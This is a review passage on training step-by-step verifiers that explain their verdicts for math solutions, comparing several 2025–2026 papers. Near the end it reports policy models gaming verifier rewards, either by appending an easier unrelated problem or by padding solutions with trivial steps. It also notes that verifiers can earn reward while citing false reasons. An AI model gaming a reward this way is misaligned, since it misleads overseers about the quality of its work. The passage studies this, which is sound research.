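A written calculation can be wrong, so in *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025; published at AAAI in 2026) had their verifier write a short analysis of each step, followed by Python code that tests it. A program runs the code and adds the output to the text, and the verifier reads the output before giving its verdict.

GenPRM's labels required no human annotators. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote up to 2,048 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, until each problem had both correct and incorrect ones. A second model produced Monte Carlo estimates from 32 to 128 completions, using more for harder problems. Zhao and colleagues converted these estimates into step labels using the kind of ratio rule that *StepWiser* considers, with a threshold of 0.8.

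The threshold has to allow for sampling noise. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after a step, and each estimate uses 64 completions, the measured ratio still falls below 1.0 nearly half the time and below 0.8 about one time in ten. In line with this, a threshold of 0.8 gave a ProcessBench score of 75.2%, compared with 73.2% for plain hard labels and 72.3% for a threshold of 1.0.

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025, wrote the explanations and the code. If the code's output contradicted the analysis, the model usually reconsidered until the two agreed. It then named the first wrong step or reported that there was none. Zhao and colleagues discarded the whole solution if any of its step labels disagreed with the ratio rule, which removed about 51% of the data. They describe the remainder as 23,000 problems, but MATH supplied only 7,500 problems, so the number must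 count solutions.

They then fine-tuned reasoning models that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had distilled from its larger R1. The 7B version scored 75.2% on ProcessBench with one explanation per step and 80.5% when averaging over eight. The Qwen team's verdict-only verifiers scored 73.5% at 7B and 78.3% at 72B. Training on the same 23,000 solutions without explanations or code gave 60.0%. Training on only a quarter of the data with explanations still gave 71.7%, so the fine-tuning probably draws out a checking ability the model already had.

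To separate the contributions of prose and code, Zhao and colleagues varied both the training data and what the verifier wrote when tested. The explaining versions average eight runs:

| Training data | Written before the verdict | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Nothing | 60.0% |
| Code | Code, not executed | 64.2% |
| Code | Code, executed | 69.6% |
| Prose | Prose | 78.8% |
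| Prose and code | Prose | 79.3% |
| Prose and code | Prose and code, not executed | 79.9% |
| Prose and code | Prose and code, executed | 80.5% |

Running the code adds 5.4 points when the verifier writes only code, but 0.6 points when it also writes an analysis. Prose alone scores within two points of the best result. A reasoning model may be able to find most errors in these solutions by working through the algebra, or the code may often test something other than what is in doubt. The scores alone can't distinguish between these possibilities.

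In one of their cases, running code does lead the verifier to the correct verdict. A solution replaces cos 86° with sin 2°, and the written analysis accepts this because it takes 86 to be 90 − 2. Running the code shows that the two values differ, at about 0.070 and 0.035. The verifier's text first raises a possible error in the code, then one in the identity, and eventually works out that 90 − 86 is 4, so the solution should have used sin 4°. The verifier judges the step incorrect, but its text is a poor explanation because it approves the substitution first and rejects it several paragraphs later.

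Zhao and colleagues also used GenPRM as a critic, so that a policy model could read its comments and revise its solution. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics sets after one round of revision and after three:

| Source of the critique | Gemma-3-12B, one round | Gemma-3-12B, three rounds | Qwen2.5-7B, one round | Qwen2.5-7B, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy model itself | 50.1% | 50.8% | 42.4% | 41.4% |
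| DeepSeek's distilled 7B model | 51.2% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| GenPRM-7B | 53.8% | 55.4% | 45.7% | 47.5% |

Without any revision, Gemma reached 48.9% and Qwen 42.4%. GenPRM started from the same series as DeepSeek's model, which hardly helped as a critic. Training on filtered explanations made GenPRM's critiques raise scores by five or six points after three rounds. But these critiques also identify which step is wrong, and Zhao and colleagues did not test giving the models the location without the reasons.

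They sent the policy model only the written analysis and left out the part with the code. In a case like the cosine one, where the correction came after the code had run, the policy model would have received an analysis that approved the faulty substitution.

### ThinkPRM and its thousand chains

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked how little training a reasoning model needs to become a good verifier. Before training their verifier, ThinkPRM, they tried prompting alone, with poor results. On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, a 14B reasoning model failed to give a usable verdict for 13% and 19% of solutions. Some models got stuck in loops or reached the length limit, and others solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution. Changing a few words of the instructions sometimes moved the results by three or four points.

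Khalifa and colleagues prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier version of the model used for GenPRM's explanations, to write "verification chains", long critiques that give a verdict on each step of a solution. The solutions and human labels came from PRM800K. They kept a chain only if it gave a readable verdict for every step it covered, matched the human label on all of them, and stayed within 4,096 tokens. They stopped once 1,000 chains had passed, roughly half of them for correct solutions. These chains contain about 8,100 step verdicts and average 1,037 tokens, or about 128 tokens per verdict.

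Training the 14B verifier on this set took an hour and a half on one GPU. At test time, the verifier writes its chain and then answers whether the solution is correct. The score is the relative probability of "yes". In one example, the verifier checks a claim that cutting a small cube from the corner of a block leaves the surface area unchanged. It recomputes the original area, raises the possibility that the claim is wrong, counts three faces removed and three exposed, and accepts the step.

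The 14B model's F1 score on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench rose from 72.8% with prompting alone to 87.3% after training. These scores appear to be based on a single verdict per solution, without requiring the verifier to locate the first error, so they aren't comparable with the standard ProcessBench scores of R-PRM and GenPRM. Random guessing scores 39.1% on this version of the test.

Some of the improvement comes from fewer unusable outputs, which fell from 13.3% to 2.3%, but that can't explain all of it. When the researchers trained QwQ-32B-Preview on its own filtered chains, its score rose from 50.6% to 73.1% even though its unusable outputs on the same problems increased from 7.9% to 15.1%.

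Khalifa and colleagues mainly compare ThinkPRM with a verdict-only verifier they trained from the same base model on all of PRM800K, about 712,000 step labels. ThinkPRM beat it by up to 8 points on ProcessBench with around 1% of the labels. The label counts exaggerate the difference in supervision, since each of ThinkPRM's labels came with reasoning written by a 32B model, about a million tokens in all. The result is still striking for anyone with a good reasoning model and little money for annotators.

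ThinkPRM also beat the verdict-only verifier outside mathematics, although all its training examples were mathematical. In best-of-N selection, it led by 8% on 86 physics questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 4.5% on 200 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. These samples are small, so if the leads are in percentage points, they amount to about seven questions and nine problems. The advantage may also depend on using a small training set, since a version trained on 65,000 chains did better on mathematics but somewhat worse outside it.

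Khalifa and colleagues also tested how much the strictness of the filter matters. They trained one 1.5B verifier on the 65,000 chains that matched every step label, and another on the 128,000 chains whose last verdict matched the correctness of the final answer. The verifier trained on the smaller, stricter set was clearly better in guided search on MATH problems.

Lucky guesses may explain this. A model checking a flawed nine-step solution can give ten possible reports, because it can place the first error at any of the nine steps or find no error. The imaginary model from before understands 40 of 100 solutions and guesses on the rest. If its guesses spread evenly over the ten reports, only 6 of the 60 survive a filter that checks the position of the error, so guesses make up 13% of what remains instead of 43%. The stricter filter gives less protection on correct solutions, because a model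 that always approves every step will match every label.

The limits the researchers report include the extra computation needed to generate explanations and the clustering of scores near 0 and 1. This clustering is expected when a verifier writes its explanation before its verdict, because once the explanation has labeled step 6 incorrect, the next word is almost certain. The verdict's probability then reflects how clearly the explanation pointed to that verdict, and gives little information about whether the explanation was right. Averaging several chains spreads the scores out. For example, if three of four chains end in a verdict of correct, the solution's score is about 0.75.

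Khalifa and colleagues call the remaining limit "step label interference". Once ThinkPRM has judged one step incorrect, it becomes more likely to judge later steps incorrect, so a single false alarm can lead to more errors in the rest of the critique. The training data may contribute to this problem. The prompt told QwQ-32B-Preview to stop at the first incorrect step, so the chains probably contain few examples of a correct step after an incorrect one. GenPRM runs a similar risk because it reads its own earlier analyses before judging each new step. R-PRM starts a new analysis for every step, but it has to go through all the earlier steps again each time.

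### What passes the filters

The three filters differ in how much they check:

| System | Writer of the explanations | What had to match or pass | What nobody checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-PRM | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Verdict on one step | The whole analysis |
| GenPRM | QwQ-32B | Verdicts on all steps; code executed | The prose, and whether the code tests the right claim |
| ThinkPRM | QwQ-32B-Preview | Verdicts on all judged steps; format; length | The prose |

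None of these filters checks whether the reasons are true. Suppose a verifier rejects the step 3x − 4 = 18 and explains that the minus sign should be a plus. The reason is false, but the explanation would still enter the training data of R-PRM or ThinkPRM because the verdict is right. Code would not necessarily help. A line of Python that expands the bracket would confirm that the step is wrong, but the false remark about the sign could stay in the text beside it. A verifier trained on such examples can learn to give correct verdicts while citing faults that the step doesn't contain.

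Explanations of correct steps get even less scrutiny. About 92% of the step verdicts in ThinkPRM's training set are "correct". Khalifa and colleagues print a sample chain in which a solution gives the side of a square as 8 feet, and the critique contains only the remark that this follows from the previous step and is "correctly stated here". The remark is true, but a model could write much the same about a false step, and training on thousands of such remarks may teach it to imitate how approvals are worded more than to check the steps.

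Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote on the filter: "Spurious chains may still exist." They do not estimate how many. An estimate would require someone to read a sample of the chains and mark each claim as true or false, which is the human labour that filtering by verdict was meant to avoid.

Work on general reward models shows one way to check the reasons themselves. *EnGRICH* (2026) evaluates critiques against feedback that people wrote about the same pair of responses. GPT-5.5 turns the human feedback into a checklist and pairs the claims in the generated critique with the items on it. If the critique makes a claims, the checklist has h items, and the matches have a total weight of M, the score is

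$$F1 = \frac{2M}{a + h}$$

A critique with five claims, three of which fully match items on a four-item checklist, scores 6/9, or 0.67, regardless of which response it prefers. A critique that reached the right verdict with invented reasons would score near zero. To filter step explanations this way, developers would need human reasons for individual steps, but PRM800K contains only labels.

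## How are verifiers taught to explain by reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, a verifier learns from its own explanations instead of imitating another model's. It writes an explanation and a verdict, and a program rewards it if the verdict matches a label. Training makes rewarded text more likely, so the verifier learns to write whatever explanations tend to end in verdicts that match the label.

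Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same input and each response gets a reward. Training then raises the probability of every token in responses that beat the group's average and lowers it in the rest. The direction and size of the change depend on the response's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

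Suppose a verifier judges the faulty step 3x − 4 = 18 four times, rejecting it three times and approving it once. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each rejection gets an advantage of 0.58 and the approval gets −1.73. Training then makes every token in the approving response less likely, including any true remarks. If all four verdicts are the same, every advantage is zero and the verifier learns nothing from that step.

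Reinforcement learning should reduce lucky guesses more than filtering once does. Suppose half of a verifier's explanations are real checks, which reach the right verdict 90% of the time, and half are guesses, which reach it 50% of the time. Keeping only the explanations with correct verdicts cuts the share of guesses from 50% to 36%. Under reinforcement learning, guesses continue to receive less reward than average, so their share should keep falling.

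### How StepWiser trains its judge

*StepWiser*, which Xiong, Zhao and colleagues at Meta released in August 2025, rewards the verifier's verdict on each step. The team first changed what counts as a step. Many researchers split solutions at blank lines, which can separate "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" from the equation it introduces and leave the verifier with nothing to check.

Xiong and colleagues wrote rules for longer "chunks", each with one purpose and an unbroken line of logic. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct divided correct solutions by these rules, and they fine-tuned the policy model on the divided solutions so that it would mark its own chunks. The average length of the 7B policy model's solutions fell from 9.9 steps to 6.8, while its accuracy on 500 MATH problems stayed at 73.3%.

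To label the chunks, the team took 40,000 problems that the policy model solved in some attempts and failed in others. The policy model wrote 16 completions from the end of each chunk, which gave a Monte Carlo estimate of its chance of success from that point. The team then compared three rules for turning these estimates into labels, including the above-zero rule and the ratio rule described earlier. The ratio rule used a threshold of 0.7 at 7B.

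The remaining rule, "effective reward", also considers the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds. With Q₀ as the chance of success before the chunk and Q₁ as the chance after it, a chunk passes if

$$Q_1 + \alpha\big[(1 - Q_0)^4 - (1 - Q_1)^4\big] > 0$$

The 7B version uses α = 0.8. If the success rate falls from 60% to 40% after a chunk, the chunk gets 0.32 and passes, because four attempts at 40% still usually include a success. The ratio rule would reject this chunk. A fall from 50% to 12.5% gives −0.29 and fails under both rules.

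With the 1.5B policy model, the above-zero rule labeled 70.2% of chunks as correct, so a judge that approved everything would have received an average reward of 0.70. Xiong and colleagues therefore dropped examples from the larger class until half the training prompts were positive and half negative.

The judge reads the problem, the earlier chunks and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". Its reward is 1 if this word matches the label and 0 otherwise. In early runs, the judge's four responses to a prompt soon all gave the same verdict, and learning stalled after about 200 training steps. The team solved this by relaxing GRPO's limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability, which kept the verdicts more varied.

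The judge is instructed to check whether the chunk contains explicit errors, but its labels are based on the chance of success. A valid chunk that leads the policy model into a dead end can therefore get a negative label. The judge then earns the reward only by rejecting the chunk. Because it is also instructed to explain the error, training on such chunks favours invented faults.

### What the reward and the explanation each contribute

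On ProcessBench, Xiong and colleagues compared the 7B judge with verdict-only verifiers that they trained by ordinary supervised learning on the same labels:

| Labelling rule | Verdict-only, supervised | StepWiser |
|---|---|---|
| Above zero | 38.9% | 53.8% |
| Ratio | 35.7% | 60.5% |
| Effective reward | 39.7% | 61.9% |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different scores for the verdict-only verifiers, with differences of at most about three points. A majority vote over eight judgements raises the best StepWiser score to 64.1%.

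StepWiser's best score is still well below those of two other 7B models, the Qwen team's verdict-only verifier (73.5%) and GenPRM (75.2%). Those two started from models with extra training in mathematics or reasoning and learned from the output of much larger models. StepWiser's judge had neither advantage, so its results are better evidence about the training method than about how good a 7B verifier can be.

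The judge also rejects many error-free solutions. On the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, the best version found the first error in 54.4% of flawed solutions but passed only 50.6% of error-free ones. This is hard to avoid when judging step by step, because wrongly rejecting a single step fails the whole solution. A verifier that wrongly rejected one correct step in ten would pass only 53% of error-free six-step solutions (0.9⁶).

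The gap between StepWiser and the verdict-only verifiers reflects two changes at once, since StepWiser both explains its verdicts and learns by reinforcement. The team separated these with further runs on the ratio labels:

| Training | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only, supervised | 24.1% | 35.7% |
| Explanations, offline on filtered examples | 23.1% | – |
| Verdict only, reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 47.9% |
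| Explanations, reinforcement learning, unbalanced prompts | – | 47.9% |
| Explanations, reinforcement learning, balanced prompts | 36.2% | 60.5% |

For the 1.5B model, reinforcement learning adds 10.2 points and explaining adds another 1.9. For the 7B model, the gains are 12.2 and 12.6 points. Xiong and colleagues think explanations help the larger model more because it already reasons better. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from only two sizes of one model family.

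Removing either the explanations or the balancing lowers the 7B score to 47.9%, but for different reasons. On the MATH part of the benchmark, the full judge found 62.6% of first errors and passed 72.6% of sound solutions. Without explanations, it found 37.6% and passed 72.0%. Without balancing, it found 41.6% and passed 80.2%, because training had rewarded approving more steps.

Dividing solutions into chunks also matters. At 1.5B with ratio labels, splitting solutions at blank lines instead of into chunks lowered the reinforcement-trained judge's score from 36.2% to 31.0%. The supervised verdict-only verifier's score hardly changed, at 24.1% with chunks and 23.9% without.

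At 1.5B, the verifier trained offline on explanations scored slightly below the verdict-only baseline, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that static examples are not enough. This is hard to accept as a general rule, since GenPRM and ThinkPRM, covered in the previous section, both improved a great deal from offline training. Both are reasoning models trained on explanations from 32B reasoning models. A small general-purpose model may learn less from such examples.

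### Using the judge, and what it cost

The team also tested the judge in a procedure they call chunk-reset search. The policy model writes one chunk, the judge accepts or rejects it, and the policy model rewrites a rejected chunk up to five times. In one example, the task is to find a two-digit number that gives a quotient of 9 and a remainder of 6 when divided by its units digit. The policy model stopped at 33, even though 33 ÷ 3 is 11. After the judge rejected this chunk, the policy model tested more digits and found 78.

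The table gives average accuracy over the 500 MATH problems and 1,000 held-out problems from NuminaMath, the collection that supplied the training problems. Both judges learned from ratio labels:

| Judge guiding the search | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B rejected tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B rejected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 0 | 57.4% | 0 |
| Verdict-only, supervised | 35.2% | 476 | 61.3% | 220 |
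| StepWiser | 36.9% | 885 | 63.3% | 295 |

StepWiser's lead here is about two points, compared with nearly 25 on ProcessBench at 7B. Xiong and colleagues interpret the extra rejected text as evidence that the judge finds more errors. But the judge may have rejected some of it wrongly, and extra attempts can help even when the judge rejects chunks at random. A fairer test would give every method the same number of tokens, counting those in the judge's analyses.

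The team also used the judge to choose training data. For each problem, they kept the correct solution with the highest average chunk score, then fine-tuned the 7B policy model on these solutions. Average accuracy rose from 60.1% for the original model to 63.0% with the best StepWiser judge, compared with 61.9% with the best verdict-only verifier and 60.9% when selection used only the final answer.

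Labelling for the 7B model took about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs, and training the judge took about five more. Generating the completions needed for the labels therefore took roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

### One verdict for the whole solution

A verifier can also be trained without step labels, by checking only its judgement of the final answer. *RL Tango* (Zha, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy model and a verifier in alternation. The verifier writes an assessment of every step and then judges the whole solution. It receives a reward of 1 if this final judgement matches the correctness of the answer, plus a smaller reward for format. Its step verdicts are used to reward the policy model, although they are never checked themselves.

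Class imbalance also caused trouble here, in the opposite direction from StepWiser. The policy model got most problems wrong at first, and the verifier soon learned to call every solution incorrect. Zha and colleagues fixed this by weighting each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of its class's count. If a batch has four times as many wrong solutions as right ones, each right one counts twice as much as each wrong one.

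RL Tango's 7B verifier scored 43.9% on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6% for a prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy model averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks when the verifier's step rewards were added to GRPO, compared with 37.0% with ordinary GRPO.

The team used a toy task with known step labels to test whether step verdicts improve when only the last judgement is rewarded. In this task, the policy model joins the last letters of the words in a list. The verifier's accuracy on single steps rose during training, along with its accuracy on whole solutions. But this is about the most favourable task possible, since one wrong letter normally makes the answer wrong. On olympiad-level mathematics problems, however, solutions with right answers often contain a faulty step.

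*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) combines the policy model and the verifier in a single 1.5B model. The model alternates between writing a step and writing a short critique with a score of 1 or 0. The critique reward depends only on whether the last score matches the correctness of the final answer. This reward changes only the probabilities of critique tokens, so the model can't increase it by learning to write answers that are easier to judge.

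Before reinforcement learning, the model imitated about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5, and it came out of this stage approving almost everything. The critique reward corrected much of that bias:

| Reinforcement learning | Faulty steps rejected | Correct steps accepted | Wrong final answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without critique reward | 31.6% | 93.9% | 21.2% |
| With critique reward | 57.3% | 85.1% | 42.6% |

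The harmonic mean of the two step measures, averaged over five test sets, rose from 46.4% to 67.4%. GPT-5-mini produced the step labels. On one of the sets, it marked nearly twice as many steps wrong as Claude Opus 4.7 did, but switching to Claude's labels barely changed the model's overall score there. Xu and colleagues have no ProcessBench result because the small model could not reliably produce the required output format.

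Even after this training, the model approved more than half of its own wrong answers. In one case, it converted 3 megaparsecs to 3,000 parsecs instead of 3 million, then approved the conversion in its critique. Critiques also made little difference to its problem-solving accuracy, which was 48.4% with them and 48.5% with a prompt that turned them off. The original model scored 41.2%, but the improvement may come entirely from the ordinary reward for right answers, which was part of the same training.

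### What a label on the answer can teach about a step

These designs can teach different things. StepWiser's reward depends on whether the judge was right about a particular chunk. RL Tango's verifier earns the same reward for rejecting a solution with a wrong answer whichever step it blames. It could solve the problem from scratch, compare answers, blame a step at random and still earn the reward. It loses the reward if it rejects a solution because of a real mistake that didn't affect the answer.

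Xiong and colleagues argue that labels on individual steps are critical, citing their score of 61.9% against RL Tango's 43.9%. The comparison isn't controlled, because RL Tango's verifier started from a base model without instruction tuning and trained on different problems, alongside a policy model that kept changing.

A newer result casts more doubt on the argument. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, used almost the same reward as RL Tango, with only 3,200 solutions labeled by outcome. Their method, TIPS, has the verifier write its reasoning, then a label for each step, then a label for the whole solution, and only that last label affects the reward. ProcessBench scores rose sharply for two 4B models from the Qwen3 family:

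| Starting model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.8% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 60.3% | 85.2% |

The same team trained a verdict-only verifier from the Instruct model, using Monte Carlo step labels, and it reached 61.7%. So a good explaining verifier does not need step labels, at least when the starting model can already check mathematics. Step labels might still help, but Fan and colleagues did not compare TIPS with an explaining verifier rewarded for individual steps.

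Some of the improvement may also come from things other than better checking. Before training, the Thinking model scored 70.1% on the MATH part of the benchmark but only 52.1% on GSM8K, which was its lowest score even though GSM8K is the easiest part. This suggests that the model had problems with output format or was too strict about what counts as an error, both of which reinforcement learning can fix quickly.

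Fan and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why the method works. Let D be the correctness of the whole solution, Y the true labels of its steps, Z the verifier's written reasoning, and R what the model has computed about the input before it writes anything. If Pₑ is the verifier's error rate on whole solutions, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is how much information the reasoning adds about the steps, in bits. On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome is before the model writes. H_b(Pₑ) is the entropy of the error rate, which is small for an accurate verifier. H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain the outcome would remain if someone revealed all the step labels.

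Suppose the outcome starts with 0.9 bits of uncertainty, the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, and knowing the step labels would reduce the uncertainty to 0.2 bits. The binary entropy of a 10% error rate is 0.47 bits, so the reasoning must carry at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.23 bits about the steps. At a 5% error rate, the minimum rises to 0.41 bits.

The guarantee is limited because D is a yes-or-no fact, so the right side can't exceed one bit, and the message "there is a mistake somewhere" could supply all of it. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution means choosing among eleven possible reports, which takes about 3.5 bits if they are equally likely. The theorem therefore can't explain why TIPS locates errors so well. A more likely explanation is that the Qwen3 models already tended to check solutions line by line, and the reward strengthened this tendency because it led to better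 final judgements.

The formula is more useful for predicting where the method will work poorly. The bound approaches zero if the outcome is obvious before the model writes or depends only loosely on the steps. In line with this, gains were smaller on tasks where a model acts as an agent, searching for information or calling tools. On these tasks, accuracy at finding the first error rose from 42.5% to 45.0% for the Instruct model and from 43.7% to 49.1% for the Thinking model. An 8B model got 3.2 points worse on one of the four agent test sets, although its average improved.

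*GPRM* (2026) describes a verifier that judges every step of a solution in order and explains its verdicts. After GRPO training, its 4B version scored 74.3% on ProcessBench, only 1.5 points below the 14B version's 75.8%.

### Explanations that no reward checks

The rewards in StepWiser, RL Tango, Stepwise Think-Critique and TIPS do not depend on whether the explanation is true. RL Tango's format score drops if a step has no justification, but not if the justification is false. StepWiser's reward does not favour giving an explanation at all. In the version without explanations, the team asked for a direct verdict, and the model stopped writing analyses within 20 training steps.

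Training can leave a false explanation uncorrected if it accompanies the right verdict. In one example from *StepWiser*, the problem is to count the ways to put four distinguishable balls into three identical boxes. The chunk under review gives 4/3 ways for a three-and-one split and 6/3 for a two-and-two split, but the correct counts are 4 and 3.

The judge correctly rejects the chunk and points out that 4/3 should be 4. For the two-and-two split, it calculates the correct count, 3, but then says the chunk "correctly states" this, although the chunk's 6/3 equals 2. During training, this response would have earned the full reward, and GRPO would have reinforced the false claim along with the true one. A policy model that relied on the critique would fix one count and leave the other wrong.

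Reinforcement learning discourages false claims only when they lead to wrong verdicts. If misreading a line often makes the judge approve faulty chunks, responses with that misreading will receive less reward and become rarer. A false remark about a second error doesn't reduce the reward if the judge has already found the first.

Work on reward models that compare whole responses also suggests that accurate verdicts don't guarantee good reasons. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on the outcome alone scored 74.9 on its final preferences, but only 27.4 and 54.3 on two measures that compare its evaluation process with references derived from human evaluations. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) identifies the same weakness and adds a separate reward for the reasons.

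## Does explaining improve the verdict enough to justify its cost?

Verifiers that explain their verdicts usually beat the verdict-only verifiers that their developers compare them with, but the two rarely differ only in the explanation. A fair test would give both the same base model, labels, training method and total computation, so that any remaining difference would come from the explanation.

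### Why most comparisons are unfair

GenPRM's main result compares it with a verifier built on a different base model. ThinkPRM and the verdict-only verifier it is compared with share a base model, but only ThinkPRM was trained on a larger model's reasoning.

The training method can matter more than the format. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4B judge to reason before choosing the better of two stories. It agreed with their reference labels 60.0% of the time before training, 64.7% after imitating a 32B model's reasoning, and 83.2% after reinforcement learning. The last two judges both reason before they answer, but their agreement rates differ by 18.5 points.

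Developers ignore computation more often than any other condition of a fair comparison. R-PRM and GenPRM both get their best results by averaging the verdicts from several explanations of each step. A verifier with a scoring head returns the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. For a fair comparison, its developer would have to use the equivalent computation on a larger verifier or more candidate solutions, and few papers do this.

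### ScalePRM's matched pair of verifiers

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) varied only computation. They mainly aimed to produce step labels without human annotators or known answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked each solution by explaining every step, marking each one correct or incorrect, and giving a final yes or no.

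The team tried several ways of turning these checks into training data, and trained two verifiers on each version. One learned to write the explanations and verdicts, the other only the verdicts. Both started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and trained for three epochs on about 63,000 checks. The last two columns give their ProcessBench scores:

| Labelling method | What the 32B model does | Verdict-only | With explanations |
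|---|---|---|---|
| Single verification | Checks the solution once | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Meta-critique | Checks once, looks for mistakes in its own check, and merges the two | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Outcome-level consistency | Checks 16 times; the team keeps one check that agrees with the majority's final verdict | 66.6% | 65.0% |
| Hybrid | Outcome-level consistency, then meta-critique | 66.9% | 63.7% |
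| Step-level consistency | Checks 16 times; the team keeps one check that agrees with the majority on every step | 67.5% | 65.7% |
| Reference-guided | Checks once with the known answer in view | 66.4% | 63.2% |

Voting on steps (step-level consistency) is stricter than voting on the final verdict (outcome-level consistency). Suppose 12 of 16 checks reject a solution, ten because of step 2 and two because of step 4. Outcome-level consistency has a one-in-six chance of keeping a check that marks step 4 as wrong, while step-level consistency always keeps one that marks step 2 as wrong. The researchers labeled 788 steps themselves without seeing the generated labels. Step-level consistency matched their labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

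Even giving the checking model the correct answer helped less than voting. Rahman and colleagues think the model anchors on that answer, accepting flawed steps when a solution's final answer is right and rejecting sound steps when it is wrong.

The verdict-only verifier scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than the explaining verifier under every labelling method, even though the explaining verifier uses more computation at test time. With step-level consistency, the explaining verifier scored higher on the MATH part of the benchmark (70.3% against 67.9%) but lower on the harder Omni-MATH part (61.0% against 65.7%).

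One possible reason is that verdicts account for little of the explaining verifier's training loss. If each step has a 60-token explanation and a one-token verdict, verdicts make up less than 2% of the tokens it learns to predict, while the other verifier is trained almost entirely on verdicts. The base model probably matters too. GenPRM's explanations greatly improved a reasoning model's verdicts, whereas Rahman and colleagues started from a general-purpose model, which they list as a limitation.

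The verdict-only verifier's labels came from checks that the 32B model had explained. Those explanations may have improved the labels, so the result doesn't show that explanations are useless, even though the trained verifier didn't need to write any.

### The order reverses in reinforcement learning

Rahman and colleagues then used both verifiers to train a policy model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO. A solution earned a reward of 1 if the verifier's final verdict was yes and the format was valid. This time the explaining verifier did better. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics sets:

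| Source of the reward | One answer per problem | Average over 16 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 34.5% | 34.6% |
| Known correct answers | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Verdict-only verifier | 44.1% | 40.3% |
| Explaining verifier | 47.4% | 45.2% |

The 16-answer average is more reliable. Two of the six sets are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, so the explaining verifier's 3.3-point lead on each in the first column is a difference of one problem. The results also don't include the spread across training runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

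The paper attributes the gain to the "richer feedback" in the explanations. But in this setup both verifiers send the policy model only a yes or a no, so the explanations can help only by making that final verdict more accurate on the solutions the policy model writes during training. ProcessBench doesn't measure that accuracy, because its solutions are fixed and come from other models.

Explaining also didn't make the verifier harder to fool. When the team removed the format rules, the policy model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could already solve. Both step verifiers judged the appended problem instead of the real one. Within 50 to 100 training steps, they were giving nearly every solution full marks while test accuracy fell towards zero. A verifier that gave only a single verdict on the whole solution wasn't fooled until about step 400.

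The policy model also exploited the explaining verifier's step verdicts. When 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps judged correct, the model padded its solutions with trivial steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps early in training to 39 later.

Raychev and colleagues trained creative-writing judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, some to reason first and others to answer at once. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32B reference judge on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train policy models, the answer-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings, according to the same reference judge.

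When the judge and the policy were both 4B models, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at an Elo rating (computed from pairwise comparisons) of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460.

There are good reasons to doubt that this comparison was fair to the reasoning judges. They were trained with GRPO, while the answer-only judges were trained by supervised imitation. The reference judge is also an answer-only model trained by imitation, so it may make the same errors as the answer-only judges, which it favoured. A limited follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

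*RRC* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a comparison of two reward models with the same 3B base model and preference data. The generative model ranked responses much better than the one with a scoring head, but was only marginally better when its scores were used for reinforcement learning. It is called generative because it predicts a preference token, so the difference may have little to do with explanations.

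Rahman et al. and Raychev et al. disagree about which kind of verifier trains better policies, but in both cases a developer relying on a fixed test would have chosen the wrong one. Developers therefore have to try a verifier in reinforcement learning before choosing it for that use.

### What 16 explanations would buy instead

Suppose a policy model has written 16 candidate solutions of 2,000 tokens each, and a verifier of the same size judges each one once. A verdict-only verifier reads 32,000 tokens and writes almost nothing. An explaining verifier also writes 16 explanations. If each is 1,000 tokens long, about the average length of ThinkPRM's training chains, they add 16,000 tokens. If each is 5,000 tokens long, they add 80,000, two and a half times the length of all the solutions combined.

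The policy model could use those tokens to write more candidates:

| Length of one solution | Extra candidates for 16 explanations of 1,000 tokens | Extra candidates for 16 explanations of 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 16 | 80 |
| 2,000 tokens | 8 | 40 |
| 10,000 tokens | 1 or 2 | 8 |

These numbers assume that a majority vote picks the answer. If a verdict-only verifier of the same size also has to read the new candidates, the numbers halve, since reading a token takes roughly as much arithmetic as writing one. Reading is much faster, though, because a model can process a whole text at once but has to write one token at a time.

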